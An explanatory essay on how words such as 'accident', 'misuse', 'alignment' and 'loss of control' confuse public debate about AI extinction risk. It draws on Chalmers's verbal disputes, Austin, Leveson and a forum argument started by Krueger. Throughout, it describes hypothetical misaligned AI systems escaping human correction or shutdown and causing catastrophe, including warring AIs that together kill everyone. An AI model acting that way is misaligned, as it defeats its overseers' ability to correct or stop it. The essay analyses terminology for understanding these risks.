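# Why public debate about AI accident risk is confused, and what the terminology contributes

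## What the warning says, and how a word can obscure it

AI accident risk is the danger that an AI system will cause harm its builders or operators did not intend. Some researchers think such harm could be enormous, up to human extinction, and much of the field of AI safety aims to prevent it. People outside the field often think the warning is about something else, such as criminals using powerful software or a machine turning evil. Some of the confusion comes from ordinary words such as "accident", "misuse", "intelligence" and "agent", which researchers sometimes use in senses that newspaper readers don't expect.

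A forum post titled *Proposal* recommends the phrase "accident risk" to people who worry about AI, and it includes an invented conversation between Alice and Bob. Alice has heard that Bob is worried about existential risk from AI, meaning a risk to the survival of humanity. She assumes he is worried about misuse, where somebody uses an AI system to do harm on purpose. Bob says no, the AI kills everyone on its own. Alice asks what else is like that. Bob offers nuclear explosions, and Alice understandably thinks he means misuse after all. He explains that he meant the old fear that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, which she has never heard of. He tries a technical term, "instrumental convergence" (roughly, the idea that an AI would find the same harmful steps useful for many different goals), and she asks a third time whether this is misuse. Bob only then mentions that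 the AI's creators did not intend the result.

By that point Alice sees about a 10 percent chance that she will look into Bob's arguments. In a rewritten version, where Bob opens with "accident risk", she puts it at about 30 percent. Alice and her estimates are fictional, so the numbers are not evidence that the phrase works. But the order of Bob's answers is instructive, because the one fact that would have settled her question comes last.

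### The warning without the vocabulary

In the scenario Bob warns about, developers build a very capable AI system that at some point behaves in a way they did not want. They fail to notice, or they notice but cannot change or stop the system in time. The damage is very large, possibly the death of everyone, and nobody intended it.

That is the whole claim. Bob has not said how likely the sequence is, or that the system hates anyone or is conscious. Nor has he said that the disaster would come as a surprise, since a developer could hear the danger described in detail, go ahead anyway, and still not want the result.

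Researchers have names for parts of the sequence. Behaviour that departs from what developers or users wanted is "misalignment", and the failure to correct it is usually called "loss of control". The published definitions of "loss of control" differ too much for the term to stand for the whole warning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies it to advanced systems that come to operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering paper, quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Neither definition includes the harm. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes another that does, in which human oversight fails and the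 consequences are "unintended and potentially catastrophic".

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also criticizes writers in this literature for often failing to separate losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to shape the world as people want, and for implying that the first leads to the second without explaining how. The criticism is fair, because a system that nobody can switch off might do very little damage. Anyone who gives the warning also needs to argue that the first loss would lead to the second.

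The phrase is also too broad in another way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies it to cases where people deliberately release highly autonomous systems, and to cases where AI systems slowly accumulate economic and political influence while people passively cede control. Some of these cases would fit Bob's description, but others would not, since someone might release such a system because they wanted the damage.

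### Assertion and connotation

A sentence asserts whatever must be the case for it to be true. A word's connotation is what it suggests beyond that. "She is thrifty" and "she is stingy" might describe the same spending habits, but only the first is a compliment.

A word's connotations can affect how people judge the thing it describes. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives "torture" and "terrorism" as examples. A philosopher can distinguish several senses of "torture" and show that two people are using different ones. In politics that settles very little, because once a community agrees to call an act torture, its attitude to the act may change completely. Which acts ought to count as torture is therefore a serious practical question, even though it is a question about a word.

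So a listener can understand an assertion correctly and still come away with a wrong picture. "Accident" may have this effect, since AI researchers disagree about whether the word also suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming or that nobody is to blame. Alice's mistake was a little different, because "AI existential risk" doesn't specify anybody's intentions and she filled the gap with a kind of danger she already knew about. Bob could have prevented this by supplying the missing information. He could also have used a word with better associations, but that would have brought in whatever else she associates with the word.

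### Vague words and ambiguous words

Vagueness and ambiguity are easy to run together, and they need different repairs.

A vague word has no sharp boundary. Two people can agree that a man is 180 centimetres tall and still disagree about whether he is "tall". The plain version of the warning also contains vague words, such as "very capable" and "very large", but this is mostly harmless. Readers can understand what Bob fears without knowing the exact number of deaths at which harm becomes "very large". If an insurance contract or a law needs a number, the people writing it can choose one.

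An ambiguous word has several meanings, and it causes confusion when speaker and listener assume different ones. In AI safety, "alignment" is such a word. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that the literature contains many definitions of it, some of them incompatible. A common definition requires an AI's goals, values and behaviour to match what its creators or operators intend. But scientists do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if they have any, so much research uses "alignment" to mean only that the system behaves as intended. An engineer who reports that a model is aligned may be reporting good test results, while the listener hears a finding about the model's values. The listener can resolve this by asking which meaning the engineer had in mind, but a vague word may have no second meaning to find.

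Some words cause confusion because their meaning depends on context. Chalmers imagines one person saying that Michael Jordan is tall and another denying it. The first is comparing him with academics and the second with basketball players, so neither is wrong about Jordan.

### When a disagreement is only about words

Chalmers's best-known case comes from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). A man walks quickly around a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk moves so that the two always face each other with the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing from north of the squirrel to east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once somebody draws that distinction, the dispute ends, because everyone already agreed about what the man and the squirrel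 did.

Philosophers call this a verbal dispute. A natural definition, which Chalmers thinks is too narrow, is that the two sides use one sentence to express two different claims and agree about the truth of both. An example from Balcerak Jackson's *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness* (2014), quoted at length in Cohnitz's *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (2020), shows why it is too narrow. An American says that more than seven billion people live on earth. A German who speaks good English replies that there are far fewer, because he wrongly believes that the English word "billion" means 10¹², as the German *Billion* does. In American English it means 10⁹. Both are speaking English and intend the standard English meaning, so strictly speaking they contradict each other and one of them has said something false, but they don't disagree about how many people there are.

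Chalmers therefore counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when two people disagree about what an expression in it means, and that is the only reason they disagree about the sentence. If it is only part of the reason, the dispute is partly verbal, and some disagreement will remain after the word is clarified. There is also verbal agreement, where two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. This is probably harder to catch, since nobody has a reason to look for it.

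Cohnitz objects that the definition requires every speaker to have beliefs, at least tacit ones, about what their words mean, whereas research on children suggests that people learn to use language before they can make judgements about it. Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, also finds problems with the existing accounts and proposes another. Chalmers anticipated some of this. He offers the definition as a first approximation and gives a looser version for anyone who doubts that speakers have such beliefs. In that version, the two sides' disagreement about S would go away if they came to agree on what the key word means. The looser version is enough for sorting out an actual argument.

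Some verbal disputes are worth having. If a contract or criminal statute contains the disputed word, somebody has to decide what it covers, and people's lives may depend on the answer. In what Chalmers calls a *mere* verbal dispute, the parties care about the man and the squirrel, and nothing depends on what the phrase means.

### The substitution test

How can two people tell which kind of dispute they are in? Asking them to define their terms is the usual advice, but most people cannot give a good definition of the words they use perfectly well. Chalmers proposes a procedure that avoids the problem. He calls it the method of elimination, and "substitution test" is a plainer name for it:

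1. Ban the suspect word T.
2. Have both sides restate, in the remaining vocabulary, what they are disagreeing about. The restatement does not have to be a perfect paraphrase. It has to capture some part of the original argument, so that settling it would help to settle S.
3. See whether one side still denies something that the other affirms. If so, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the two now have a clearer version of it. If they cannot find any such claim, it was very probably about the word.

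Chalmers tries this on the question of whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer. Without the word "murderer", people still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, so the dispute is about more than a word. When people dispute whether Pluto is a planet, it is hard to find any fact about Pluto on which the two sides differ without using the word "planet". They may still disagree about how to use the word, for example about whether astronomers should respect tradition in naming things.

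A version of the test was circulating on internet forums before Chalmers's paper appeared. *Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) names it after a party game in which players must describe a word without saying it or a handful of related words. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, is stricter than Chalmers about replacement words. He tells people to avoid synonyms and newly coined words too, and to describe instead what they would observe and how the thing works inside. Chalmers allows new labels. In an argument about freedom he would write "freedom₁" for the ability to do what one wants and "freedom₂" for the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices, then ask what the parties disagree about once they have both terms. The labels are harmless as long as everyone remembers that they are abbreviations, but people tend to forget this in a heated argument,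 which is a reason to prefer Yudkowsky's rule.

His example is the old puzzle about a tree that falls in a deserted forest. Albert says it makes a sound and Barry says it does not. If neither may use the words "sound" or "noise", Albert says that the falling tree produces vibrations in the air, and Barry says that it produces no experience of hearing in anybody. The next step, which is easy to skip, is to ask each man whether he accepts the other's restatement. Barry agrees that the air vibrates and Albert agrees that nobody heard the tree, so the dispute is over.

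Suppose Barry had answered instead that air does not vibrate unless an ear is nearby. A recording device left in the forest would then prove one of them wrong, and the word "sound" would have been hiding a real disagreement about physics. Yudkowsky's own contrasting example is an argument about whether Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. One man uses "human" to mean a being that hemlock will kill, and the other uses it to mean a being that will survive. They may agree that Socrates is human without noticing that they disagree about whether he will die.

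A shared term can also hide disagreement among people who think they agree. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that at least half of any group of futurists would say yes if asked whether artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He suspected that their forecasts would conflict if they had to describe what they expected to see and couldn't use the term or words like "computer" or "think".

The test can fail when there are no other words for the disputed concept. Chalmers's example is an argument about which acts are right. If the two sides can't use "right", they will restate the argument with "ought". If they can't use "ought" either, they may have no way to state their disagreement, even though they agree on every other fact about the act. The test would then class the dispute as verbal, which Chalmers thinks is wrong. He argues that some concepts are so basic that no plainer words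 exist for them, and he counts moral obligation and consciousness among the likely cases. He also thinks such concepts are rare. The concept of a car isn't one of them, so two people who agree on everything about an object except whether to call it a car are arguing about the word.

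## What "accident" asserts and what it suggests

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used the word before Bob did. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) expected that people would one day tell a program what they wanted and leave it to work out the means. He warned that the more methods we let such a servant choose from, "the more we expose ourselves to accidents and incidents". We might find out too late that it had misinterpreted our goals, as happens to people who make wishes in old stories. He also wrote that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead programs that make themselves more powerful to put their goals ahead of ours. Minsky later revised the text, but that phrase is already in his "Society of Mind" version of October 1984.

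Sharkey (2017), in *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, looked for the origin of the phrase "AI accident" and found no earlier description of misaligned AI as an accident. If he is right, the word has implied blame from the start, because it suggested that the designer was careless.

The phrase "AI accident" appeared in print in 2012, in a University of Cambridge article about a planned centre for the study of extinction-level risks. In it, the philosopher Huw Price recalled that Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, had told him that in pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price (2013) retold the story in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, where the phrase was "artificial intelligence-related accident" and Tallinn thought such a death was as likely as one from those diseases,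 not more likely. Both versions are Price's recollection of a conversation in a taxi, so "accident" may have been his word and not Tallinn's.

Four years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems for people who build machine learning systems and defined accidents three times in slightly different words. In the abstract, accidents are "unintended and harmful behavior" that may come from poor design. In the introduction, they happen when developers specify the wrong objective, are "not careful about the learning process", or make other implementation errors. At the start of the next section, an accident is a case where the designer had some task in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results".

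"Unintended" and "unexpected" are different conditions. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. A designer who rewards the robot only for cleaning might expect some broken vases without wanting any. Those breakages are accidents under the abstract's wording ("unintended") but not under the later wording ("unexpected"), because the designer expected them. Nothing in the paper depends on the difference, but later writers chose different versions. Sharkey quotes "unintended", while *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes "unexpected" as the definition.

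### Four things a hearer may conclude

Someone who hears that a disaster was an accident may conclude that nobody intended it, that nobody foresaw it, that nobody is to blame, or that it was fairly small. Only the first seems to be part of what the word asserts. We can test this by denying each conclusion and seeing whether the sentence still makes sense. "It was an accident, and he did it on purpose" is a contradiction, but "It was an accident, and the inspectors had warned them for years" is an ordinary thing to say, as are "It was an accident, and the company was entirely to blame" and "It was an accident, and it killed four thousand people".

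The word "accident" therefore only suggests something about foresight, blame and size, and a speaker can cancel those suggestions by adding a few words. But people usually use a label like "accident risk" without the extra words, and hearers may then accept what it suggests.

### Austin's donkeys

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's 1956 address to the Aristotelian Society, "A Plea for Excuses" (reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers*, 1961), is the best-known attempt to say what "accident" means in everyday English. It contains two stories about shooting a donkey, which The Spectator's *The philosophical puzzles of the British Socrates* retells. In both, your donkey and mine graze in the same field. In the first, I take a dislike to mine, shoot it, and then discover that the dead donkey is yours. In the second, I aim at mine, but it moves as I fire and the bullet hits yours.

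Austin says that I shot your donkey by mistake in the first story and by accident in the second. In the first, I hit the donkey I aimed at but was wrong about whose it was. In the second, I knew which donkey was which, but something went wrong between the aim and the result.

Hansen and Chemla (2015), in *Linguistic experiments and ordinary language philosophy*, tested several of Austin's distinctions experimentally. The results were mixed overall but supported the distinction between accidents and mistakes. Rudrum (2013), in *Shooting a donkey*, is more doubtful that Austin's oppositions always hold, and tries this one out on Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, where a fatal accident leads to a mistake that drives the plot.

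By Austin's standard, much of what AI researchers call accidents would be mistakes. Amodei and colleagues describe designers who make such a mistake by writing down the wrong objective, so that the system does harm even if it learns that objective perfectly. When a robot that is still learning tries putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet, however, the designers may have chosen the right objective, and the harm comes from the learning process. "AI accident" covers both cases, which is reasonable for a technical term. But an ordinary speaker may think the system departed from its designers' objective when the researcher means that the objective itself was wrong.

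Neither story settles whether I am to blame. I may have been careless in checking which donkey was mine, or in firing into a field with two donkeys. In a clearer case from *J L Austin on excuses*, a man digs a trench across a road to channel rain to his geraniums. He must answer for any accident the trench causes, even if he never intended one or imagined one could happen. The chapter *Responsibility for mistakes* discusses a milder excuse, "Yes, I broke your vase, but I didn't mean to". The speaker admits causing the damage but denies *full* moral responsibility, which leaves open how much remains.

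### What safety engineers mean

Engineers who investigate crashes and explosions have needed a definition of "accident" for much longer than AI researchers have. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, works in system safety, an approach that aerospace engineers created in the 1950s for American ballistic missiles, according to MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. Ladkin's article on the field's terminology quotes her 1995 definition of an accident as an unwanted, unplanned (but "not necessarily unexpected") event that causes at least a certain amount of loss.

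The words in brackets cancel the suggestion that nobody foresaw the event. The people analysing the system decide in advance what counts as a loss and how much of it makes an accident. The definition therefore sets a minimum loss but no maximum, so the end of humanity would qualify. The definition doesn't mention blame. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson wants explanations of accidents to "go beyond assigning blame" because engineers need to learn about every factor involved, including social and organizational ones. She doesn't exclude blame out of leniency. Her later book, *Engineering a Safer World*, criticizes the way we design systems in which operator error is inevitable and then blame the operator instead of the design.

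The word "accident" may also suggest that the machine malfunctioned. A commenter under Sharkey's post objected that accidents are aberrations from a system's normal behaviour, whereas the central worry about advanced AI is that its normal behaviour would be destructive. But in the engineering literature, machines often cause accidents while doing what their specifications require. Leveson traces nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. For example, nobody told the Mars Polar Lander's programmers that sensors in its landing legs might produce false signals, or that the software should ignore those signals until the craft was within forty metres of the surface. The software followed its instructions, and the lander was lost. In an accident at a chemical reactor, the programmers never learned that the water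 valve had to open before the catalyst valve.

Some AI writers now use the word the same way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) has a chapter on "accidental catastrophe" that includes successful optimization among the causes.

The engineers' definition is awkward to borrow because "accident" can also cover deliberate harm. In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, a later set of slides, Leveson treats "accident" as another word for loss and says that it includes "inadvertent and intentional losses", which brings in security. Damage that a saboteur plans is still unplanned from the point of view of the system's owners, so even the lack of intention, which seems like the settled part of the word's meaning, depends on whose intentions are meant. An engineer who had learned this usage could hear Bob say "accident risk" and still not know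 whether he was worried about an attack.

### The case for using it

Sharkey wanted people in AI safety to say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk" in many cases. His main argument concerns newcomers, who he assumes are sceptical. The word makes it clear to them at once that the danger involves no malice. It also lets a speaker start with things that have already happened, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, or court software that had picked up racial bias. The speaker can then move to a household robot that cooks the cat because its owner told it to cook something for dinner, and eventually to a very powerful system with a badly designed objective. Sharkey says that an AI accident has no "presupposed upper bound". Because each step is small, the listener may never feel that the story has become science fiction.

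He also thought the word would help in meetings. A government official who brings up human extinction at work may get laughed at, especially by superiors. If the agenda already says "AI accidents", it includes the largest ones unless someone excludes them. He wanted engineers to see preventing accidents as part of their job, too. He observed that people who design roads and bridges talk about car accidents and bridge collapses, not "car risk" or "bridge risk", which could also mean air pollution or the ruin of the horse trade.

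*Proposal*, the 2023 post with Alice and Bob, adds an argument from regulation. It classes the danger with industrial accidents from heavy machinery because society handles those much more strictly than it handles AI. A factory can't satisfy the authorities by meaning well, by having an expert with a brilliant safety plan, or by pointing out that machines in China might injure people too. *Proposal* also favors the word "accident" because it discourages people from attributing human desires and morals to a machine.

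This argument works only if people hold factories responsible for their accidents. *Proposal* therefore treats "accident" as a reason for inspections and rules, while the word's best-known critic thinks it relieves the builders of responsibility.

### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

That critic is the AI researcher David Krueger. His *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) mainly attacks the habit of classifying every danger as either accident or misuse, but he also objects to the word "accident" itself. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, as he thinks they would any technology that can harm outsiders. He argues that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everybody for a large personal benefit. If a catastrophe follows, he thinks calling it an accident makes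 it sound unpredictable and absolves the people who caused it. He writes that they "should have known better" and that some of them "almost certainly did".

Several researchers replied that they don't hear the word that way. John Wentworth associates "accident" with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, as in most industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes said he couldn't follow Krueger's paragraph, since people get blamed for accidents all the time. He gave the example of a driver who accidentally crashes through the front door of an IKEA after friends dare them to drive for 20 seconds with their eyes closed. He also pointed to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which assigned plenty of blame. Nobody thought its title prejudged the question. Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

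In his comment, Shah agreed that "accident" suggests innocence when used outside discussions of products and technology. But he thought Krueger's preferred word, "structural", was worse in this respect, because it sounds as if the structure was at fault and no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger called this a good point.

Olivier Coutu defended Krueger's sense of what "accident" suggests. He said that people who work in road safety are abandoning the word because it suggests that the driver didn't see the crash coming and shouldn't take the blame. A later section covers experiments on whether the choice of word changes how readers judge a crash. Coutu also distinguished "accidentally" from "an accident". Byrnes had heard radio presenters make fun of a young man who accidentally locked himself out of the house naked. Coutu accepted "accidentally" there, but doubted that the presenters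 would have called the event "an accident".

Byrnes and Coutu made the most progress when they discussed a child who breaks a vase and says "It was an accident!" Byrnes imagines the parents answering "Well, you should have been more careful", which accepts that it was an accident and blames the child anyway. But he also thinks the child is asking for much less blame than if the act had been deliberate. Coutu agrees, but thinks the reduction is larger. Coutu concludes that nobody should use the word "accident" when they don't want to reduce the blame, for instance when a company's safety measures are sloppy.

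The examples from Wentworth, Byrnes and Shah show that "accident" is compatible with a great deal of blame. They don't show that the word has no effect on blame, and Byrnes's own reading of the child suggests that it has some. The size of the effect probably depends on what the hearer already suspected. Alice thought Bob was talking about people who do harm on purpose, so calling the harm an "accident" answered a question she had. If an AI company is accused of recklessness and its spokesman replies that the disaster was an accident, he is denying that the company wanted to kill its customers, which nobody alleges, and his reply will sound like an excuse. Krueger and Byrnes may both be reporting their own usage accurately, Krueger with the spokesman's case in mind and Byrnes with Alice's. Byrnes suggested something similar when he wondered whether the difference was one of dialect or profession,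 and he promised to add a few clarifying words in future.

The replacements proposed in the thread also have problems. Evan Murphy suggested "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger answered that researchers who hear about "recklessness risk" will notice that they don't feel reckless and decide that the problem lies elsewhere. Another commenter offered "disaster", but as Bensinger said, a deliberate mass killing is also a disaster, so Alice would still have the same problem. Krueger thought "unintentional" would usually be better. It keeps the literal meaning of "accident" without most of the connotations, though nobody would naturally say "unintentional risk".

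### Four test cases

The table applies the four possible conclusions to three cases from the thread and one invented case. In the invented case, a laboratory's staff warn that a system may be catastrophically dangerous, the managers release it anyway, and the catastrophe happens.

| Case | Not intended? | Not foreseen? | Nobody to blame? | Small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Only in its details | No | In deaths, yes; in cost, no |
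| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Yes | Doubtful, above all for the second crash | No | No, 346 people died |
| Driver who shuts his eyes on a dare | Yes | No, the danger was obvious | No | Fairly |
| Laboratory that ignores warnings | Yes | No, the staff had warned of it | No | No |

Only the first column has a "Yes" in every row, and English speakers readily call the first three cases accidents. This is good evidence that "accident" doesn't strictly require the conclusions in the other columns.

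The column on foresight is hard to fill in because the answer depends on how one describes the event. The designers of the reactor at Three Mile Island knew that reactors can lose their cooling water, so they built emergency cooling systems, but they did not predict the particular series of failures that partly melted the core. Likewise, a developer might truthfully say that nobody foresaw how a system would go wrong, even though many people had foreseen that it would. Krueger anticipates this defence and argues that failing to predict the particular failure is no excuse.

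People are most likely to disagree about the laboratory case. The catastrophe is an accident under both the wording in the abstract of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Leveson's 1995 definition. Krueger would disagree, since he wrote in the thread that "A known side-effect is not an accident."

Both answers seem right for some versions of the story. If the staff had put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred, "accident" would fit about as well as it does for the driver with his eyes shut. If they had put it at ninety-nine in a hundred, the managers would be more like a man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo. He may have no wish to kill the passengers, but nobody would call their deaths an accident. The word stops fitting somewhere between these figures, but at no exact point. "Intended" is unclear too. When Bensinger said the distinction was about what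 developers intend, Krueger asked whether he meant an outcome they sought or merely one they could predict. The insurance bomber did not seek the deaths, yet most people would say that he killed the passengers intentionally.

So the more certain AI builders are that disaster will happen, the worse "accident" describes what they are doing, and the more reasonable Krueger's complaint becomes.

### The size of the claim

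Bensinger objected that "accident" sounds minor, though he didn't share the worry about blame. He wrote that accidentally breaking a plate is an accident, while accidentally destroying a universe is "something a bit worse than that".

The second conversation in *Proposal*, which is meant to show the word working, supports his view. When Bob says "accident risk", Alice thinks of a car crash or an industrial accident and asks whether he wants more laboratory testing. He explains that the damage would reach far beyond the laboratory. She then suggests nuclear weapons tests and biological hazards, and he says that the accident might be larger than a nuclear explosion. Alice immediately understands from the word that Bob isn't talking about malice, but he has to correct her twice about the scale of the damage, and he still hasn't mentioned that everyone might die.

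Some readers of Sharkey's post saw this as worse than an inconvenience. One called it a motte-and-bailey, which means defending an ambitious claim by retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the modest claim is that we should prevent accidents, and the ambitious one is that machines far more capable than people pose a long-term danger. This commenter pointed out that AI researchers already care about accidents in the narrow sense, and might welcome the phrase because they are thinking of self-driving cars. The speaker gets "fewer funny looks", but only by muddling the two claims, and the result is what Chalmers would call verbal agreement.

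Another reader thought "AI accidents" suggested robots bumping into things, which most robotics engineers already spend their time preventing. He worried that a student who signed up for a course on AI accidents wouldn't know whether to expect that or the control of superhuman systems. He also worried that if governments started funding the work, university departments might relabel their existing work, as chemists did when there was money in nanotechnology.

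Sharkey answered that sceptics and worriers agree about part of the scale. Both want to prevent small accidents, and they disagree only about whether very large ones are likely, so he thought a phrase covering the whole range represented the extent of their disagreement accurately. That is a fair defence if the listener knows how wide the range is, and Sharkey's article makes this clear with examples from court software to an unstoppable machine. His reply about money is less reassuring. He thought research on the most advanced systems was more likely to be underfunded if funders saw it as a separate field, because few people like paying for it, and that treating the two kinds of work as one would let funding for the other kind reach it too. A funder who had only wanted safer robots might reasonably feel misled by the word "accident".

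Amodei and colleagues had made the opposite choice a year earlier. They kept the word "accident" but put the extreme scenarios aside, arguing that people could discuss accidents productively without them and that including them could lead to imprecise speculation. A machine learning engineer who agreed with their paper had agreed to work on five technical problems without taking any position on whether AI might kill everyone. Bob, however, wants Alice to consider that possibility. If he used Murphy's suggestion from the Krueger thread, "catastrophic accident risk", she would at least know that he isn't talking about car crashes, though she may find it harder to agree with him.

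## How AI risk is divided, and what "AI risk" is taken to mean

Researchers usually contrast "accident" with "misuse", and for several years many of them sorted everything that could go wrong with AI into these two categories.

Avin's Cambridge lecture *Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2018) divided AI risk into a grid. One column was for accident risk, also labelled "AI Safety", and the other was for malicious use, labelled "AI Security". The rows separated the near term from the long term. The suggested reading on accidents was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the near term and *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines far more capable than people, for the long term. For malicious use, the near-term box listed a new report that Avin had helped to write, and the long-term box contained only a sad face.

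*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes dividing AI risk into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach. It defines misuse risk as the possibility that people will use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, for example by faking a video of a politician. Accident risk is harm from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes.

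Dividing AI risk into misuse and accidents is useful in practice because the two call for different experts. People who worry about misuse borrow ideas from fields such as biotechnology, including the review of dangerous research before publication. Those who worry about accidents turn to machine learning engineers for systems that humans can understand and that don't fail badly in unfamiliar conditions.

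### Causes further back

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that dividing AI risk into misuse and accidents left out a great deal. Someone looking for misuse asks which person did wrong, and someone looking for an accident asks which system misbehaved, so both tend to stop at the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterexample is the railways' role in the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking train timetables meant that a European government had to mobilize its whole army quickly or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war that few had wanted. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if this account is right, the trains contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

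Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this way of looking at risk "structural" and apply it in two directions. In one direction, AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. For example, nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, and AI that could find hidden submarines and missiles might remove that assurance. A frightened government might then fire first in a crisis, starting a war that might not involve any AI systems.

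The situation people work in can also change how they build AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed somebody, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

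More capable engineers might have helped, but anyone in that job would have felt the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that changing one person's behaviour often barely changes the level of risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide. They therefore propose remedies that change everyone's incentives, such as regulation, legal liability and treaties, and want historians and social scientists to help design them.

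They offered structure as a perspective to use alongside the other two, not as a third category. In a later guide to the idea, two researchers who broadly agreed with them pointed out that if structure is a way of looking at any risk, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural. One can ask only how much incentives contribute to a particular danger, and how much changing them would reduce it.

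### Krueger's case against the pair

Krueger does make a claim about percentages. His 2023 post begins by saying that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and he compares it to climate change. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most of the danger comes from competition and cut corners. Developers race one another, ignore costs that fall on outsiders, and persuade themselves that they can skip a precaution.
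2. "Accident" does not describe this, because it makes an obvious and neglected danger sound unpredictable.
3. "Misuse" does not describe it either, because it suggests a villain who set out to cause the disaster and succeeded.
4. Writers nevertheless present accident and misuse as the only two possibilities.
5. The pair therefore gives people a false picture of the problem, and researchers should stop using it without a caveat.

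The first premise is a claim about the world, so changing the terminology can't settle it. Krueger offers little evidence for it beyond remarking that even Yudkowsky's stories of doom are full of races and of teams that rationalize cutting corners. This shows that incentives contribute to the risk, but not that they are the main cause, since a team with no rivals and plenty of time might still fail if the technical problem were hard enough. Krueger could answer the guide's point about percentages by saying instead that incentives contribute heavily to most of the ways AI might kill everyone, and the rest of his argument would still work.

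The second premise depends on what "accident" suggests, and people interpret the word differently. The third is the most likely of the four to be true, because very few people want everyone to die. Krueger bases the fourth on memory. Every written use of the two words he could recall treated them as a dichotomy, except where the writer also mentioned structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's description of the prevailing approach gives this premise some independent support.

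Krueger thinks Amodei and colleagues were probably right to use the distinction in 2016, as a simplification, when the point was that misuse was not the only danger. But he worries that people who think in terms of accidents will tell developers to be more careful and won't notice the incentives that push developers towards less caution. He also expects listeners who hear nothing about incentives to imagine either a machine that spontaneously becomes conscious and goes rogue or some dull reliability problem. He predicts that more people will find the structural story plausible, but he gives no evidence for this.

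### Whether intention divides the cases

When another commenter asked what words he would use instead, Krueger answered that the distinction was hardly ever useful and that people should just say exactly what they are talking about. Byrnes then did this by describing two cases in which an AI kills every human. In case A, the people who turned it on didn't want that, and in case B they did. Byrnes said that ordinary people assume he means B, even after he has told them 25 times that he means A, so he wanted a short way to distinguish the two cases.

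Bensinger thought the two words might be badly chosen but that the concepts behind them were "very natural". The concepts distinguish cases by whether the developers intended the terrible thing their AI does. He added, in a reply to Byrnes under Krueger's post, that the distinction is easier to see when one considers outcomes other than extinction. Hardly anyone would kill all of humanity on purpose, but somebody might well use an obedient AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship.

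Bensinger also counts some mixed cases as accidents, such as when someone builds an AI to become dictator but fails to make it obey and loses control of it. The would-be dictator's wishes make no difference if he can't carry them out at all, and the disaster will look much like one that a well-meaning laboratory might cause.

The rule makes sense for someone trying to prevent the disaster by technical means, because the same engineering failure happened in both cases. A police force would probably want to class the two cases differently, because it might have stopped the dictator by arresting him but would have had no reason to arrest the laboratory's staff.

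Byrnes gave a harder case, in which two countries are at war and each orders its AI to win. Both systems do what their generals want, and together they kill everyone. Byrnes said that this was neither unintended behaviour by an AI nor misuse. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers had intended human extinction.

Byrnes and Krueger were both right, because Byrnes was talking about the AI systems' behaviour, which was intended, and Krueger was talking about the outcome, which was not. Bensinger's formula, in which the AI does terrible things that its developers did or didn't intend, can refer to either. In most examples this doesn't matter, because bad behaviour and bad outcomes go together. Byrnes accepted that "accident vs misuse" was a poor dichotomy for the most extreme risks, but he regarded cases like the war as exceptions that one can usually put aside, whereas Krueger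 thinks that unclear intentions are common. That disagreement is about how often AI will cause disasters while doing what somebody told it to do, rather than about terminology.

### Mixtures

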